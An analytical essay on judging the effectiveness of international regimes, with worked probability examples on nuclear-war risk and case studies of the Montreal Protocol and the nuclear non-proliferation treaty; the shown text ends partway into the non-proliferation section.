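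Coders for the regimes database that Breitmeier, Young and Zürn built compared the state of a problem at the end of a period with its state at the beginning, rather than with a collective optimum. They then judged separately how much the regime had contributed to any change. A regime that brought a large improvement but left most of the problem unsolved can therefore rate well in the database and poorly in the study by Miles and colleagues. On the database's scale from 0 to 1, the average was 0.79 for compliance and 0.63 for change in the problem.

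Breitmeier and colleagues analysed both sets of data and found in each that regimes did better when people understood the problem well. In the database, demanding and detailed rules went with higher compliance and larger contributions to solving the problem. But once the analysis allowed for other factors, including how demanding the rules were, regimes with higher compliance contributed less to solving the problem. This result rests on only 70 observations, many from the same regimes, and it doesn't show that obeying rules does harm, but it is a good reason not to treat a compliance rate as a rough guide to progress. The models also explained success much better than failure, and they missed every case in which a regime became less effective over time.

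In the database, legally binding rules were also associated with smaller contributions to solving the problem. But Sprinz, in *Effectiveness*, describes a more recent study, from 2019, that found binding agreements on European water quality more beneficial than non-binding ones. The two findings may not conflict. The water study compares agreements on one kind of problem in one region, whereas the database covers problems as different as whaling and hazardous waste, and governments may accept binding rules more readily on some of those problems than on others.

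## Judging a regime when the disaster has not happened

For the solvent treaty, an evaluator could measure what the factories released. A regime meant to prevent a rare disaster, such as a nuclear war, changes the probability of that disaster, but nobody can observe this probability directly. The evaluator therefore has to estimate actual performance (AP) as well as the no-regime counterfactual (NR). The evaluator can observe only that the disaster has not happened yet, which could mean that the regime works, that the danger was always small, or that everyone has been lucky.

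### The rule of three

Surgeons face the same difficulty when an operation has gone well for every patient so far. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, remind them of a simple formula. If something has not happened in n cases, and n is above 30, the highest rate that is still plausible is about:

upper limit = 3 / n

A surgeon who has lost none of 100 patients cannot rule out a death rate of 3% by the usual 95% standard. If each operation has a probability p of death, the chance of n operations without a death is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. At any higher death rate, the chance of a record with no deaths is below 5%.

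Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. That is 81 years, so the upper limit is 3/81, or 3.7% a year. Many different levels of risk fit the record:

| True chance of nuclear use each year | Chance of 81 quiet years | Chance of at least one use in the next 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 3.7% | 5% | 98% |
| 1% | 44% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 92% | 10% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 1% |

If the chance of nuclear use were 1% a year, people would have needed only moderate luck to avoid it since 1945, and they would probably see it within a century. Their historical record so far would be the same as in a world 100 times safer.

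The formula assumes that the risk is the same every year and that the years are independent. Neither is true of nuclear weapons. Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018), in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, stress that the danger depends on current politics. If nearly all the risk since 1945 fell in ten tense years, the chance of nuclear war in each of them could have been as high as 26% without making the absence of a nuclear war surprising. The 3.7% figure limits only the average yearly risk, so it would badly understate the danger in the next tense year.

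Years are not independent if the same weakness persists from one to the next. A warning system may have a flaw that matters only in a severe crisis, and any number of calm years would hardly test it. The evaluator would do better to count crises than years. If five severe crises had occurred without nuclear use, the chance of nuclear use in the next one could still be as high as 45%.

### Fifty quiet years

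Suppose the yearly risk of a disaster would be 1% without a regime. One person thinks the regime halves the risk to 0.5%, and another thinks it does nothing. Bayes's rule gives the amount by which a quiet period should change the odds between these two views:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the quiet period if the regime works / chance of it if the regime does nothing)

The chance of 50 years without a disaster is 78% if the regime works and 61% if it doesn't, so such a record raises the odds that the regime works by a factor of only 1.29. Someone who began with even odds should now be 56% confident that it works. A sceptic who began at 20% should move to 24% and a believer who began at 80% to 84%, so they would still disagree almost as much as before.

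An observer who starts at even odds that the regime works would need about 585 years without a disaster to become 95% confident that it does. Even if the regime works, the chance of going that long without one is only about 5%, so the observer would probably never reach that confidence.

A disaster would not prove whether the regime works either. If one happened in year 51, confidence that the regime works should fall from 56% to 39%, but many people would declare it a failure. The regime in this example is still very valuable, because it reduces the chance of a disaster within 50 years from 39% to 22%.

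It is also hard to start without an opinion. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that different starting points, each meant to be neutral, can lead to conflicting advice when an event has never occurred. For the 81 nuclear years, two common choices give average estimates of 1.2% and 0.6% a year.

### Near misses

Since evaluators can learn so little from the outcome, they look for substitutes. Near misses are attractive because they are much more common than disasters. In *Too Close for Comfort*, Lewis, Williams and colleagues (2014) describe 13 cases between 1962 and 2002 in which they argue someone nearly used nuclear weapons. In 1979 American warning staff mistook an exercise tape for a real attack. In 1980 a faulty computer chip caused another false alarm, and in 1995 Russia mistook a research rocket for a possible missile. Lewis and colleagues conclude that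 the world has been lucky, and that individuals sometimes prevented nuclear use by disobeying protocol.

*“On the brink”—really?* (Tertrais, 2017) examined 37 alleged crises and 12 technical incidents and concluded nearly the opposite. With rare exceptions, the people in charge had been careful, and the incidents ranged from "not-so-close" to "very distant".

Part of the disagreement is about facts. During the Cuban missile crisis, the US Navy dropped depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. In one account, the commander ordered his crew to ready the torpedo, and a fellow officer, Vasili Arkhipov, refused to allow the launch. In another, Arkhipov helped calm the commander, but the submarine never came close to firing. Baum and colleagues compiled 60 incidents, including the Second World War, and declined to rate how close each came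 to nuclear war because experts disagree so much.

Without such ratings, a count of near misses adds little. Suppose there were 60 in 81 years and none led to nuclear use. By the rule of three, the chance that a near miss ends in nuclear use is at most 3/60, or 5%. Multiplying this by the 60/81 near misses per year gives a yearly risk of at most 3/81, the same 3.7% as before. The actual risk depends on how close the near misses came. If each had a 1% chance of ending in nuclear use, the yearly risk was 0.7%, but if each had a 1 in 10,000 chance, it was 0.007%.

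The count of near misses depends on how secretive governments are, and Lewis and colleagues note that the public knows little about incidents in China or North Korea. A regime that persuades governments to report their mistakes will seem to increase near misses, just as better inspection seemed to increase violations at the solvent factories. If an officer prevented a war by breaking the rules, the near miss is poor evidence that the rules work.

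### Intermediate steps

An evaluator can also divide the path to a disaster into steps and study each one. Baum and colleagues describe a model by Martin Hellman of a crisis like the one over Cuba leading to full-scale war between Russia and the United States:

yearly risk = rate of triggering events × chance of a crisis × chance of nuclear use × chance of full-scale war

Hellman based the first two numbers, 0.06 triggering events a year and a one-in-three chance that an event becomes a crisis, on only three events in the historical record. There is no historical data for the last two, so he tried values from 10% to 50% for each. The result ranges from 0.02% to 0.5% a year, a 25-fold difference.

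The model is still useful for judging a regime, because an evaluator who uses it has to say which step the regime is supposed to affect. But the steps can affect each other. A new warning system that gives half as many false alarms halves the risk only if officers react to each alarm as they did before. If they trust the new system more and become twice as likely to pass an alarm up to their leaders, the risk stays the same.

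A very low risk estimate also has to allow for mistakes in the model. *Probing the Improbable* (2008) gives the example of Castle Bravo, an American nuclear test in 1954. The designers' model left out the contribution of one form of lithium, which turned out to be large, and fallout from the test fatally irradiated a Japanese fisherman. Suppose a model puts a risk at one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the model is badly wrong and the true risk is one in a thousand. The overall risk is then about 11 in a million, nearly all of it from the possibility of error.

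Stocks of dangerous material are easier to count than steps in a hypothetical crisis. A smaller stock gives thieves less to steal, but the risk need not fall in proportion. Lewis and colleagues' list of missing material includes 100 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium from a Pennsylvania plant in the 1960s, which would be a tiny fraction of a large national stockpile but is enough for several bombs. Smaller arsenals are not necessarily safer either. *Nuclear war as a global catastrophic risk* says that we often do not know whether measures such as arsenal cuts would help or harm overall.

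When no disaster has happened, an evaluator can also judge a regime by the quality of its inspections and safeguards. Evidence that safeguards stop something is more informative than counts of visits and trained staff, which measure only inputs. Some of the evidence comes from real failures. In July 2012 three protesters got through four fences and reached a building at an American uranium plant, and in 2007 a bomber crew flew six nuclear-armed missiles across the United States, apparently without knowing it. Governments can also test safeguards deliberately by sending in pretend intruders or hiding an item for inspectors to find. These tests cover only the tricks the testers think of and the sites inspectors are allowed to enter.

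Exercises let officials practise for an emergency, and an evaluator can time their decisions and see where messages get lost. But the participants usually know that nothing real is at stake, and the organisers choose a scenario that their procedures can handle. An exercise may also cause the emergency it was meant to prepare for. Two of the 13 cases that Lewis and colleagues describe began that way. One involved the 1979 training tape, and the other was Able Archer, a 1983 NATO exercise that they say Soviet officials misread.

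### What experts think the risk is

Evaluators can also ask people for an overall estimate of the risk. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest such survey of nuclear experts and collects the results of earlier ones. It also surveys superforecasters, people with an unusually good record at predicting political events. The last column of the table shows each forecast spread evenly over its period.

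| Who and when | Event | Median forecast | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 nuclear experts, 1997 | Use in combat by 2047 | 29% | 0.68% |
| 79 security experts, 2005 | Nuclear attack within ten years | 20% | 2.2% |
| 12 experts on catastrophic risks, 2022 | Nuclear weapons reduce world population by 10% or more by 2100 | 8% | 0.11% |
| 88 superforecasters, 2022 | Same | 4% | 0.05% |
| 110 nuclear experts, 2024 | At least 10 million deaths before 2045 | 5% | 0.26% |
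| 41 superforecasters, 2024 | Same | 1% | 0.05% |
| Sample of the US public, 2024 | Same | 10% | 0.53% |

The estimates differ partly because they cover different events, and a single attack is more likely than one that kills millions. But when three groups answered the same question in 2024, their medians still differed tenfold. All the yearly figures are below 3.7%, so 81 years without an attack cannot show that any of them is too high. Even the pessimistic 2005 forecast of 2.2% a year implied a 63% chance of reaching 2026 without an attack.

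It is hard to know which group to trust. The superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that were settled fairly quickly, and nobody has scored them on nuclear wars. The experts know more about the weapons, but people who worry about nuclear war may be more likely to become experts on it. Most participants also lived in the United States or Western Europe, and very few lived in East Asia, Eastern Europe or the Middle East.

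An estimate can also depend on how the possible outcomes are divided into options. Peter Scoblic and Josh Rosenberg discuss what a forecaster with no other information should say about nuclear use in Ukraine. If the options are "contained" and "large-scale war", and the forecaster treats them as equally likely, the chance of large-scale war is 50%. If the forecaster splits "contained" into five versions, from an isolated accident to fighting that reaches neighbouring countries, and treats all six options as equally likely, the chance of large-scale war drops to 17%.

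Williams and colleagues also asked experts how much six policies, including a secure communications network for leaders in a crisis, would reduce the risk of catastrophe. The median expert thought that the six together would halve it. If governments adopted all six and no catastrophe happened by 2045, the odds that the policies had halved the risk, rather than done nothing, would rise by a factor of 1.03.

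### Records written by survivors

If a nuclear war had killed everyone, nobody would be here to record it. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that people therefore underestimate the risk of this kind of catastrophe. Suppose 1,000 planets like Earth each had a 50% chance of a catastrophe that only one in ten would survive. The catastrophe would miss 500 planets, and 50 of the others would survive it. Of the 550 planets still inhabited, only 50, or 9%, would have a catastrophe in their past. Inhabitants who took 9% as the risk would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5. For a catastrophe that nobody survives, Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we should have no confidence in risk estimates based on the historical record.

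Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that survival is itself evidence that the risk is low. Suppose a catastrophe always kills everyone, and that 1,000 planets have a 50% chance of one and another 1,000 have a 10% chance. Then 500 of the dangerous planets survive and 900 of the safer ones. No surviving planet has a catastrophe in its past, but 64% of the survivors are safer planets, so their inhabitants are right to feel somewhat reassured. Where some catastrophes are survivable, Thomas shows that the evidence from survival cancels the bias in the historical record. Thomas also imagines a Martian who studies Earth from a safe distance. Unlike us, the Martian could have seen Earth destroyed, but we have the same evidence and should reach the same conclusion.

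*Against Anthropic Shadow* makes a similar case with two guns, one that fires 999 times in 1,000 and one that fires once in 1,000. Someone who picks a gun at random, plays Russian roulette and survives should be fairly sure of having picked the safer gun. According to the article, the bias remains only under the special assumptions that there are many inhabited planets and that we compare ourselves only with observers at the same point in their planet's history.

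Thomas has the stronger argument. The dispute matters less for nuclear weapons than for giant asteroids, because most kinds of nuclear use would leave many people alive to record them. The absence of nuclear use since 1945 is evidence, but only as much as the rule of three allows.

### When the danger was never real

The quiet years may have a simpler explanation, which is that there was nothing to prevent. Add this possibility to the earlier example and give all three explanations the same chance at the start:

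| Explanation | At the start | After 50 quiet years | After 500 quiet years |
|---|---|---|---|
| There was never any danger | 33% | 42% | 92% |
| The regime halves a 1% yearly risk | 33% | 33% | 7% |
| The regime does nothing about a 1% yearly risk | 33% | 25% | 1% |

A long record without a disaster mostly supports the view that the danger was imaginary, so supporters who cite it as proof of the regime's success are using evidence that favours their opponents. Geer (2015) describes how the public might answer warnings of a "digital Pearl Harbor" by saying that if one were likely, it would have happened by now, and that each day without one makes it less likely. This reasoning is sound, but people tend to greatly overestimate how much they can learn from a few decades without a disaster.

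*How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* describes fears that a particle collider at Brookhaven, in New York, might create a black hole or a strange form of matter that would consume the Earth. If governments had responded with a treaty limiting the energy of all colliders, every country might have obeyed it, physicists would have cancelled experiments, and the Earth would have survived. The treaty would have seemed to pass all three tests (compliance, behavioural change and problem-solving), even though there was no disaster to prevent and its only effect was a loss of knowledge.

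Evaluators can avoid this mistake by looking for evidence of the danger that does not depend on the regime. Cosmic rays have produced similar collisions on the Moon for 4.5 billion years without destroying it. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* reports that physicists used this to calculate upper bounds on the risk over the collider's ten-year life, ranging from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 50 billion depending on their assumptions. They later accepted that more pessimistic assumptions could invalidate the argument. For some dangers, such as those that biologists feared from early recombinant DNA, researchers can run experiments instead.

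Nuclear weapons clearly work, but it is uncertain how likely leaders are to use them, and this danger too may be smaller than many people believe. Gavin (2020), in *How Dangerous?*, suggests that there has arguably been no real threat of thermonuclear war since the Cuban missile crisis. If so, regimes created since then have had less risk to remove than their supporters think.

A regime against a danger that turns out to be imaginary may still have been a sensible precaution. Suppose it cost $1 billion, and there was a 10% chance that the danger was real and the regime would prevent $100 billion of damage. The expected benefit was $10 billion, so adopting the regime was a good decision. But if the danger was not real, the regime prevented no damage, and an evaluator who is asked whether it solved a problem should say that it did not.

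## The ozone regime under each yardstick

The ozone regime is easier to judge than a regime against nuclear war, because scientists can measure both the harmful chemicals in the air and the damage they do. The ozone layer absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once used in refrigerators, aerosol sprays and foam, drift up to the layer and release chlorine, which destroys ozone. Every country has joined the treaty that controls these chemicals. The World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* notes that many people regard the agreement as the most successful environmental treaty ever.

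The Montreal Protocol of 1987 originally required industrial countries to freeze their production and consumption of five CFCs at 1986 levels, then cut them by 20% from 1993 and by 50% from 1998. At meetings in London in 1990 and Copenhagen in 1992, members replaced the CFC cuts with a complete phase-out, which took effect in industrial countries in 1996. They also added other chemicals, including HCFCs, the weaker ozone destroyers that industry first used as substitutes. Developing countries got later deadlines (2010 for CFCs) and help from a Multilateral Fund. Members may not trade the controlled chemicals with countries outside the treaty. The Kigali Amendment of 2016 added HFCs, later substitutes that do not destroy ozone but do warm the climate.

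### Compliance

The Ozone Secretariat, the United Nations office that serves the treaty, says members have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances. The figure is based on the production, imports and exports that governments report each year. It leaves out uses that the treaty exempts, anything that governments hide or do not know about, and chemicals already inside old refrigerators and foam, which leak for decades.

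In the early years, industrial countries did more than the rules required. Industry figures show that production of the two main CFCs had roughly halved by 1993, although the 1987 text required a cut of only 20% by then. One explanation is that the rule was too easy, which is why Downs and colleagues called the treaty shallow. But companies may also have moved quickly because they expected members to tighten the rule, as members did in 1990 and 1992. The compliance record fits both explanations.

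Some countries missed their deadlines. In 1995 Russia and several of its neighbours told the other members that they could not give up CFCs by 1996 because their economies were in crisis. The members restricted Russia's CFC exports but mostly responded with a new timetable and international money to close factories. Russia stopped making CFCs at the end of 2000. Chayes and Chayes would have recommended much the same treatment for a country that lacked the means to comply.

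### The illegal CFC-11

After 2010 no member was supposed to be making CFC-11, which manufacturers had used mainly to blow foam. Atmospheric scientists found out that somebody still was. They estimate emissions from a simple balance:

emissions = yearly change in the amount in the air + amount that breaks down each year

CFC-11 lasts about 52 years in the air on average, so roughly 1/52 of it breaks down each year. If the air holds 5.4 million tonnes, about 104,000 tonnes break down in a year. If the total falls by only 50,000 tonnes, the world must have released about 54,000 tonnes that year. Most of this would be legal leakage from old foam, and that leakage should gradually decline.

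In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that the fall in CFC-11 had slowed by about half after 2012. They estimated that emissions had risen by 13,000 tonnes a year, or about 25%, although changes in the upper atmosphere might explain as much as half of the apparent rise. Governments had reported close to zero production since 2006.

A year later Matthew Rigby and colleagues traced 40–60% of the rise to eastern China, mainly Shandong and Hebei provinces. They used monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan, where CFC-11 readings jump when the wind blows from a source, and weather models that track the air back to its origin. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had found 18 Chinese companies that admitted using CFC-11 in foam. China's government inspected foam makers and closed illegal production sites. By 2019 global emissions had fallen back to roughly their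 2008–2012 level.

The extra emissions equaled about 1% of the world's annual CFC production in the late 1980s, so they did not undo the phase-out. But the breach lasted for years without appearing in any member's report. Scientists never located the source of the rest of the rise, partly because large areas of the world are too far from any monitoring station.

Members have not yet fixed this weakness. In November 2026 they discussed new stations in poorly covered regions, particularly in the Global South, but could not agree on how to run them. They also discussed HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas that chemical plants produce as a by-product. The atmosphere contains more of it than governments' reports imply. The Ozone Secretariat says members asked for more scientific analysis and encouraged governments to share their data voluntarily.

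Measurements of the air confirm one part of the compliance verdict, that countries made big cuts in CFCs, but not a figure as precise as 99.5%.

### Would countries have cut anyway?

The best-known argument that the treaty changed little at first comes from Murdoch and Sandler (1997), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good*. The ozone layer is a pure public good, meaning that everyone benefits from it whether or not they helped pay for it. As with acid rain, a government acting alone will still pay for some protection. Richer countries can afford more, so without cooperation, cuts should rise with national income. Murdoch and Sandler found that CFC cuts in the late 1980s did rise with income, in nearly a straight line. They concluded that the treaty's first targets were consistent with what countries would have done voluntarily.

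Wagner (2009), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good?*, objected to the data because many of the emission figures were imputed, or estimated to fill gaps. The imputed figures showed larger cuts than the figures countries reported to the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), and the imputation method seemed to have created the link between income and cuts.

Filling in missing emissions data from national income can make cuts appear proportional to income. Suppose two countries have no emissions data, and their national incomes are 1,000 and 100. A statistician assumes that each emitted one tonne per unit of income in the first year and 0.9 tonnes in the last. The estimated cuts are then 100 tonnes and 10 tonnes, exactly in proportion to income. When Wagner repeated the analysis with the UNEP figures, they did not support a positive straight-line relationship.

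Murdoch and Sandler (2009) replied in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good and the Montreal Protocol*, defending their use of data from the World Resources Institute, a research organisation. They argued that governments were responding to the information available at the time, which was what the institute's dataset contained. They added that the UNEP figures could be misleading if major producers stockpiled CFCs before switching to substitutes.

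The point about stockpiles is fair, because a country that makes CFCs and stores them has not yet released them. The other defence is weaker. A government might have used the institute's estimates to judge what other countries were doing, but the size of its own cut depended on what its factories and consumers did. Even a clear correlation would not be conclusive, because big economies would also make the biggest cuts in tonnes if a treaty required every country to cut by the same percentage.

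Wagner's objection removes much of the evidence that countries would have made the early cuts anyway, but it does not show that the treaty caused them. Other evidence suggests that countries made some cuts on their own. The United States banned CFCs in most aerosol sprays in 1978, nearly a decade before the treaty, and a few other countries took similar steps. In March 1988, after a scientific panel reported widespread ozone loss, DuPont, the largest producer, announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether, although the treaty required only a 50% cut. But the national bans had limited effect. World production of the two main CFCs fell for several years, then began rising again in the early 1980s as other uses grew.

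Economists who looked at a longer period reached a very different conclusion from Murdoch and Sandler's. They studied how CFC production changed with income per person in about 30 countries from 1976 to 1988, before the treaty came into force. Production per person rose with income until a country reached about $16,000 a head in 1986 dollars, then fell. Projecting this relationship forward, they estimated that production would have tripled over the next fifty years without the treaty.

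This turning point suggests that the two studies are more compatible than they look. The United States was already past it, so under the projection we would expect some voluntary cuts in the richest countries. Most of the growth would have come from countries that were still much poorer.

Still, a tripling is probably too high an estimate of what would have happened without the regime. The projection is based almost entirely on years when governments did not know how bad the damage was. Scientists described the ozone hole over Antarctica only in 1985, and firmly linked it to CFCs a few years later. Without a treaty, governments would have learned about the hole anyway, and some would have acted.

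The economist Dugoua found that patents and scientific articles mentioning CFC substitutes increased sharply after 1987, compared with those mentioning other industrial chemicals that the treaty did not affect. This suggests that the regime helped create the technology that later made compliance cheap, whereas a common account holds that agreement was cheap because substitutes were already available. But the discovery of the ozone hole, at almost the same time as the treaty, also gave companies a reason to look for substitutes. The comparison cannot separate the two effects, because the hole gave companies no reason to replace the other chemicals.

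### Scores under different baselines

The effectiveness score, which is the share of the possible improvement that a regime delivered, makes the disagreement clearer. The table below uses rounded, illustrative numbers, with world CFC production in 1986 set at 100. Production that triples in fifty years grows by about 2.2% a year, so it would reach 107 in 1989 and 241 in 2026. The optimum is 50 for 1989, assuming a crash programme could have cut production that far, and zero for 2026.

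| Year judged | Assumption about a world without the regime | NR | AP | CO | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 | Countries make the same cuts anyway | 90 | 90 | 50 | 0 |
| 1989 | Production keeps growing slowly | 107 | 90 | 50 | 0.30 |
| 2026 | Every country phases out CFCs anyway | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2026 | Rich countries stop, and the rest reach 60 | 60 | 1 | 0 | 0.98 |
| 2026 | Production keeps growing slowly | 241 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |

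The assessment for 1989 depends entirely on the baseline. Under one baseline the regime had no effect, and under the other it achieved nearly a third of what was possible.

The 2026 scores are much less sensitive to assumptions about what would have happened without the regime. When a regime has almost reached the optimum, its score is close to 1 unless the world would have come almost as far without it. To give the ozone regime a low score for 2026, an evaluator has to believe that nearly every country would have given up CFCs on its own. Murdoch and Sandler's evidence covers only a few years at the start, so it can't support that claim.

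The claim also fits poorly with how poorer countries behaved. China joined the treaty in 1991 and India in 1992, only after the 1990 London meeting had created the Multilateral Fund. The fund has since paid for the switch to substitutes, and in November 2026 members agreed on a budget of $695 million for 2027–2029, about half of it left over from earlier years. The ban on trade with outsiders gave countries another reason to join. It is therefore fairly safe to say that the regime greatly changed behaviour from the 1990s on, but its effect in the late 1980s remains uncertain.

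The score is much less informative about how much CFC production the regime prevented. The last two rows have almost the same score, but the regime prevented 59 units of production in one and 240 in the other.

### The state of the ozone layer

The 1987 text would not have solved the problem even with perfect compliance. CFC-12, one of the two main CFCs, lasts about 100 years, so only about 1% of it breaks down each year. If emissions add 5% a year to the amount in the air, they have to fall by four-fifths just to stop that amount from growing. A 50% cut would have left it growing by about 1.5% a year. Under the problem-solving yardstick, the 1987 regime was inadequate, and the later amendments deserve most of the credit.

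Even after the phase-out, recovery is slow. According to WMO, ozone-depleting substances high above Antarctica have fallen only about a third of the way from their peak around 2000 to their level before the ozone hole. The regime has phased out 99.5% of the chemicals, but that figure measures what countries make and use, rather than what is left in the atmosphere.

Scientists usually count the ozone layer as recovered when it returns to its 1980 level. In their 2022 assessment for the treaty's members, they expected this around 2066 over the Antarctic, by 2045 over the Arctic and by 2040 elsewhere if current policies continue, according to WMO. The full text of the next edition is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), and may revise these dates.

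The size of the ozone hole in a single year is weak evidence of the trend. The 2025 hole was the fifth smallest since 1992, but the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring, according to NASA's *Ozone Hole Reaches Its 2026 Maximum*. The 2026 hole was so large because the polar vortex, a ring of cold winds that traps air over Antarctica, was unusually strong. At its largest, the hole covered 10.5 million square miles. ABC Audio's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) reports an estimate by Paul Newman, who leads NASA's ozone research team, that it would have been 1–2 million square miles larger if ozone-depleting substances had still been at their peak. Weather can easily hide a difference of that size, 10–19%, in any one year.

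Separating recovery from weather therefore takes a long record. In a 2025 study, Peidong Wang, Susan Solomon and colleagues did this for the Antarctic. They used climate models to work out the pattern of recovery, by height and month, that falling levels of ozone-depleting substances should produce. They also simulated the changes that natural variation and greenhouse gases could cause. They then looked for the expected pattern in satellite data from 2005 onwards. By 2018 the match was good enough to attribute the recovery mainly to the fall in ozone-depleting substances with 95% confidence.

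This is strong evidence that reducing the chemicals is healing the ozone layer. Showing that the treaty caused the reduction requires the evidence on behaviour. Together, the two kinds of evidence make the ozone regime one of the few whose effect researchers can trace from rules to behaviour to real-world outcomes. The ozone layer is recovering, but it will take about 40 more years to recover fully.

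### The world avoided

Atmospheric scientists have also simulated a world in which nobody limited these chemicals. In 2009 Newman and colleagues assumed that production would have grown by 3% a year. In their model, 17% of the world's ozone was gone by 2020 and 67% by 2065, compared with 1980. The ultraviolet radiation that causes sunburn more than doubled in the northern mid-latitudes in summer. In 2015 Martyn Chipperfield and colleagues, who also assumed growth of 3%, found that the Antarctic hole would have been 40% larger by 2013 and that a deep hole would have opened over the Arctic in 2011.

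The growth rate matters more the further ahead a model looks:

| Yearly growth in production from 1987 | Production in 2020 (1987 = 1) | Production in 2065 (1987 = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 2.7 | 10.0 |
| 2.2% (triples in fifty years) | 2.1 | 5.6 |
| 1% | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| None | 1 | 1 |

Growth of 3% was not extreme for the mid-1980s, when production was rising. But the results for 2065 assume that production keeps growing for 78 years, even as the ozone layer collapses and people get sunburnt within minutes. Governments would surely have acted long before then, with or without a treaty. These models therefore show what would have happened without any limits, which is worse than what would have happened without this regime.

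The results for 2013 are more useful to an evaluator because they assume only 26 years of growth in production, and governments would have had less time to react. Even so, they are better read as an upper limit on the regime's effect than as an estimate of it. The damage would still have worsened without that growth, because CFCs last so long that they would have kept accumulating even at the 1987 level of production.

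### Effects on the climate

CFCs are also powerful greenhouse gases, so phasing them out had a large climate benefit that the ozone figures leave out. In 2007 Guus Velders and colleagues estimated that by 2010 the treaty would be preventing emissions equivalent to about 11 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. They assumed that emissions would otherwise have grown by 2–3% a year. In 2021 Paul Young and colleagues, assuming growth of 3%, estimated that the world would have been about 2.5°C warmer by 2100 without the treaty. About 0.8°C of that warming would have come from ultraviolet damage to plants, which would have absorbed less carbon dioxide. The 2100 estimate has the same weakness as the 2065 one.

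The regime also created a climate problem, because manufacturers replaced the chemicals it was phasing out with HFCs, which do no direct harm to ozone but are greenhouse gases. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026), HFC consumption was growing by 10–15% a year by 2016, mainly because of this substitution and because people were buying more cooling equipment. HFC emissions reached the equivalent of 1.45 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2020. This is about an eighth of the yearly saving that Velders and colleagues estimated for 2010, so the regime's overall effect on the climate was still strongly beneficial.

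The Kigali Amendment requires members to cut HFCs by 80–85% in stages, with final deadlines between 2036 and 2047. Of the Montreal Protocol's 198 parties, 175 have ratified it. The Ozone Secretariat reports that almost all of them have met their first targets, and that world production and consumption peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024. It says that without the amendment, emissions were on course to reach 4.26 billion tonnes by 2050, which implies growth of about 3.7% a year.

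It is too early to say how much of the recent fall the amendment caused. The European Union passed its own law to cut HFCs in 2014, two years before Kigali. The way the amendment sets its limits also makes the first targets easier to meet. For most developing countries, including China, the baseline is their average HFC use in 2020–2022 plus 65% of their earlier baseline for HCFCs. Governments knew this in advance, so they had a reason to let HFC use rise in those three years. Production and consumption in developing countries started falling in 2023, a year before their first limit applied. Companies may have been preparing for the limit, or may have made more than they needed while the baseline was being set.

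Estimates of the amendment's benefit also vary with what they include. The 2022 assessment estimated that the amendment would avoid 0.3–0.5°C of warming by 2100, according to the International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026). At the November 2026 meeting, the head of the Ozone Secretariat spoke of up to 1°C, but that figure also includes the benefits of more efficient cooling equipment.

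### The feedstock exemption

The treaty doesn't limit ozone-depleting substances that factories use as feedstocks, the raw materials for other chemicals. When members wrote the exemption, they expected such use to decline and only about 0.5% of the material to escape. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) describes an April 2026 study which found that feedstock use rose by 163% between 2000 and 2024 and that about 3.6% of the material now escapes. Emissions are therefore about 19 times what they would be if use had stayed at its 2000 level and 0.5% escaped.

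The study estimates that feedstock emissions at current rates could delay the recovery of the ozone layer over the mid-latitudes by about seven years, with a range of 6 to 11. The exemption makes these emissions legal, so they do not lower any member's compliance rate, even though they may do more damage than the illegal CFC-11 did.

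## The nuclear non-proliferation regime under each yardstick

Supporters of the nuclear non-proliferation regime mainly credit it with keeping governments from building nuclear weapons. Scientists could check the ozone regime by sampling the air, but weapons that were never built leave nothing to sample. The non-proliferation regime's members also disagree about which problem it was meant to solve.

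### The bargain

The regime centres on the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which came into force in 1970. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China), all of which had tested a weapon before 1967. Every other party promises not to acquire nuclear weapons and accepts safeguards, which are inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to check that nuclear material stays in civilian use. In return, these countries keep the right to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five commit to pursuing disarmament. Barnum and Lo explain in *Is the NPT unraveling?* that negotiators paired the promises of non-acquisition and disarmament because few people expected other countries to renounce the weapons indefinitely while five countries kept them.

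The treaty has three goals, which are to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, promote the peaceful use of nuclear energy, and achieve disarmament. The goal on spread is much more precise than the goal on disarmament. A country either has a nuclear weapon or does not, and inspectors look for signs that it is building one. The disarmament clause, Article VI, requires negotiations in good faith but sets no warhead limit or deadline and doesn't provide for inspections.

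The goals can also conflict, because a country can use the same reactors and enrichment plants for electricity and for bombs. In 1974 India, which never joined the treaty, tested a device containing plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied after India promised to use it peacefully. Seven supplier countries then formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group and restricted their exports. The restrictions made it harder to build a bomb, but many countries outside the group thought they undermined the treaty's promise of access to peaceful nuclear technology.

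### Six findings of non-compliance

The NPT has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). Only India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan never joined. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, but members have never agreed whether the withdrawal was valid, so the total of 191 usually includes North Korea.

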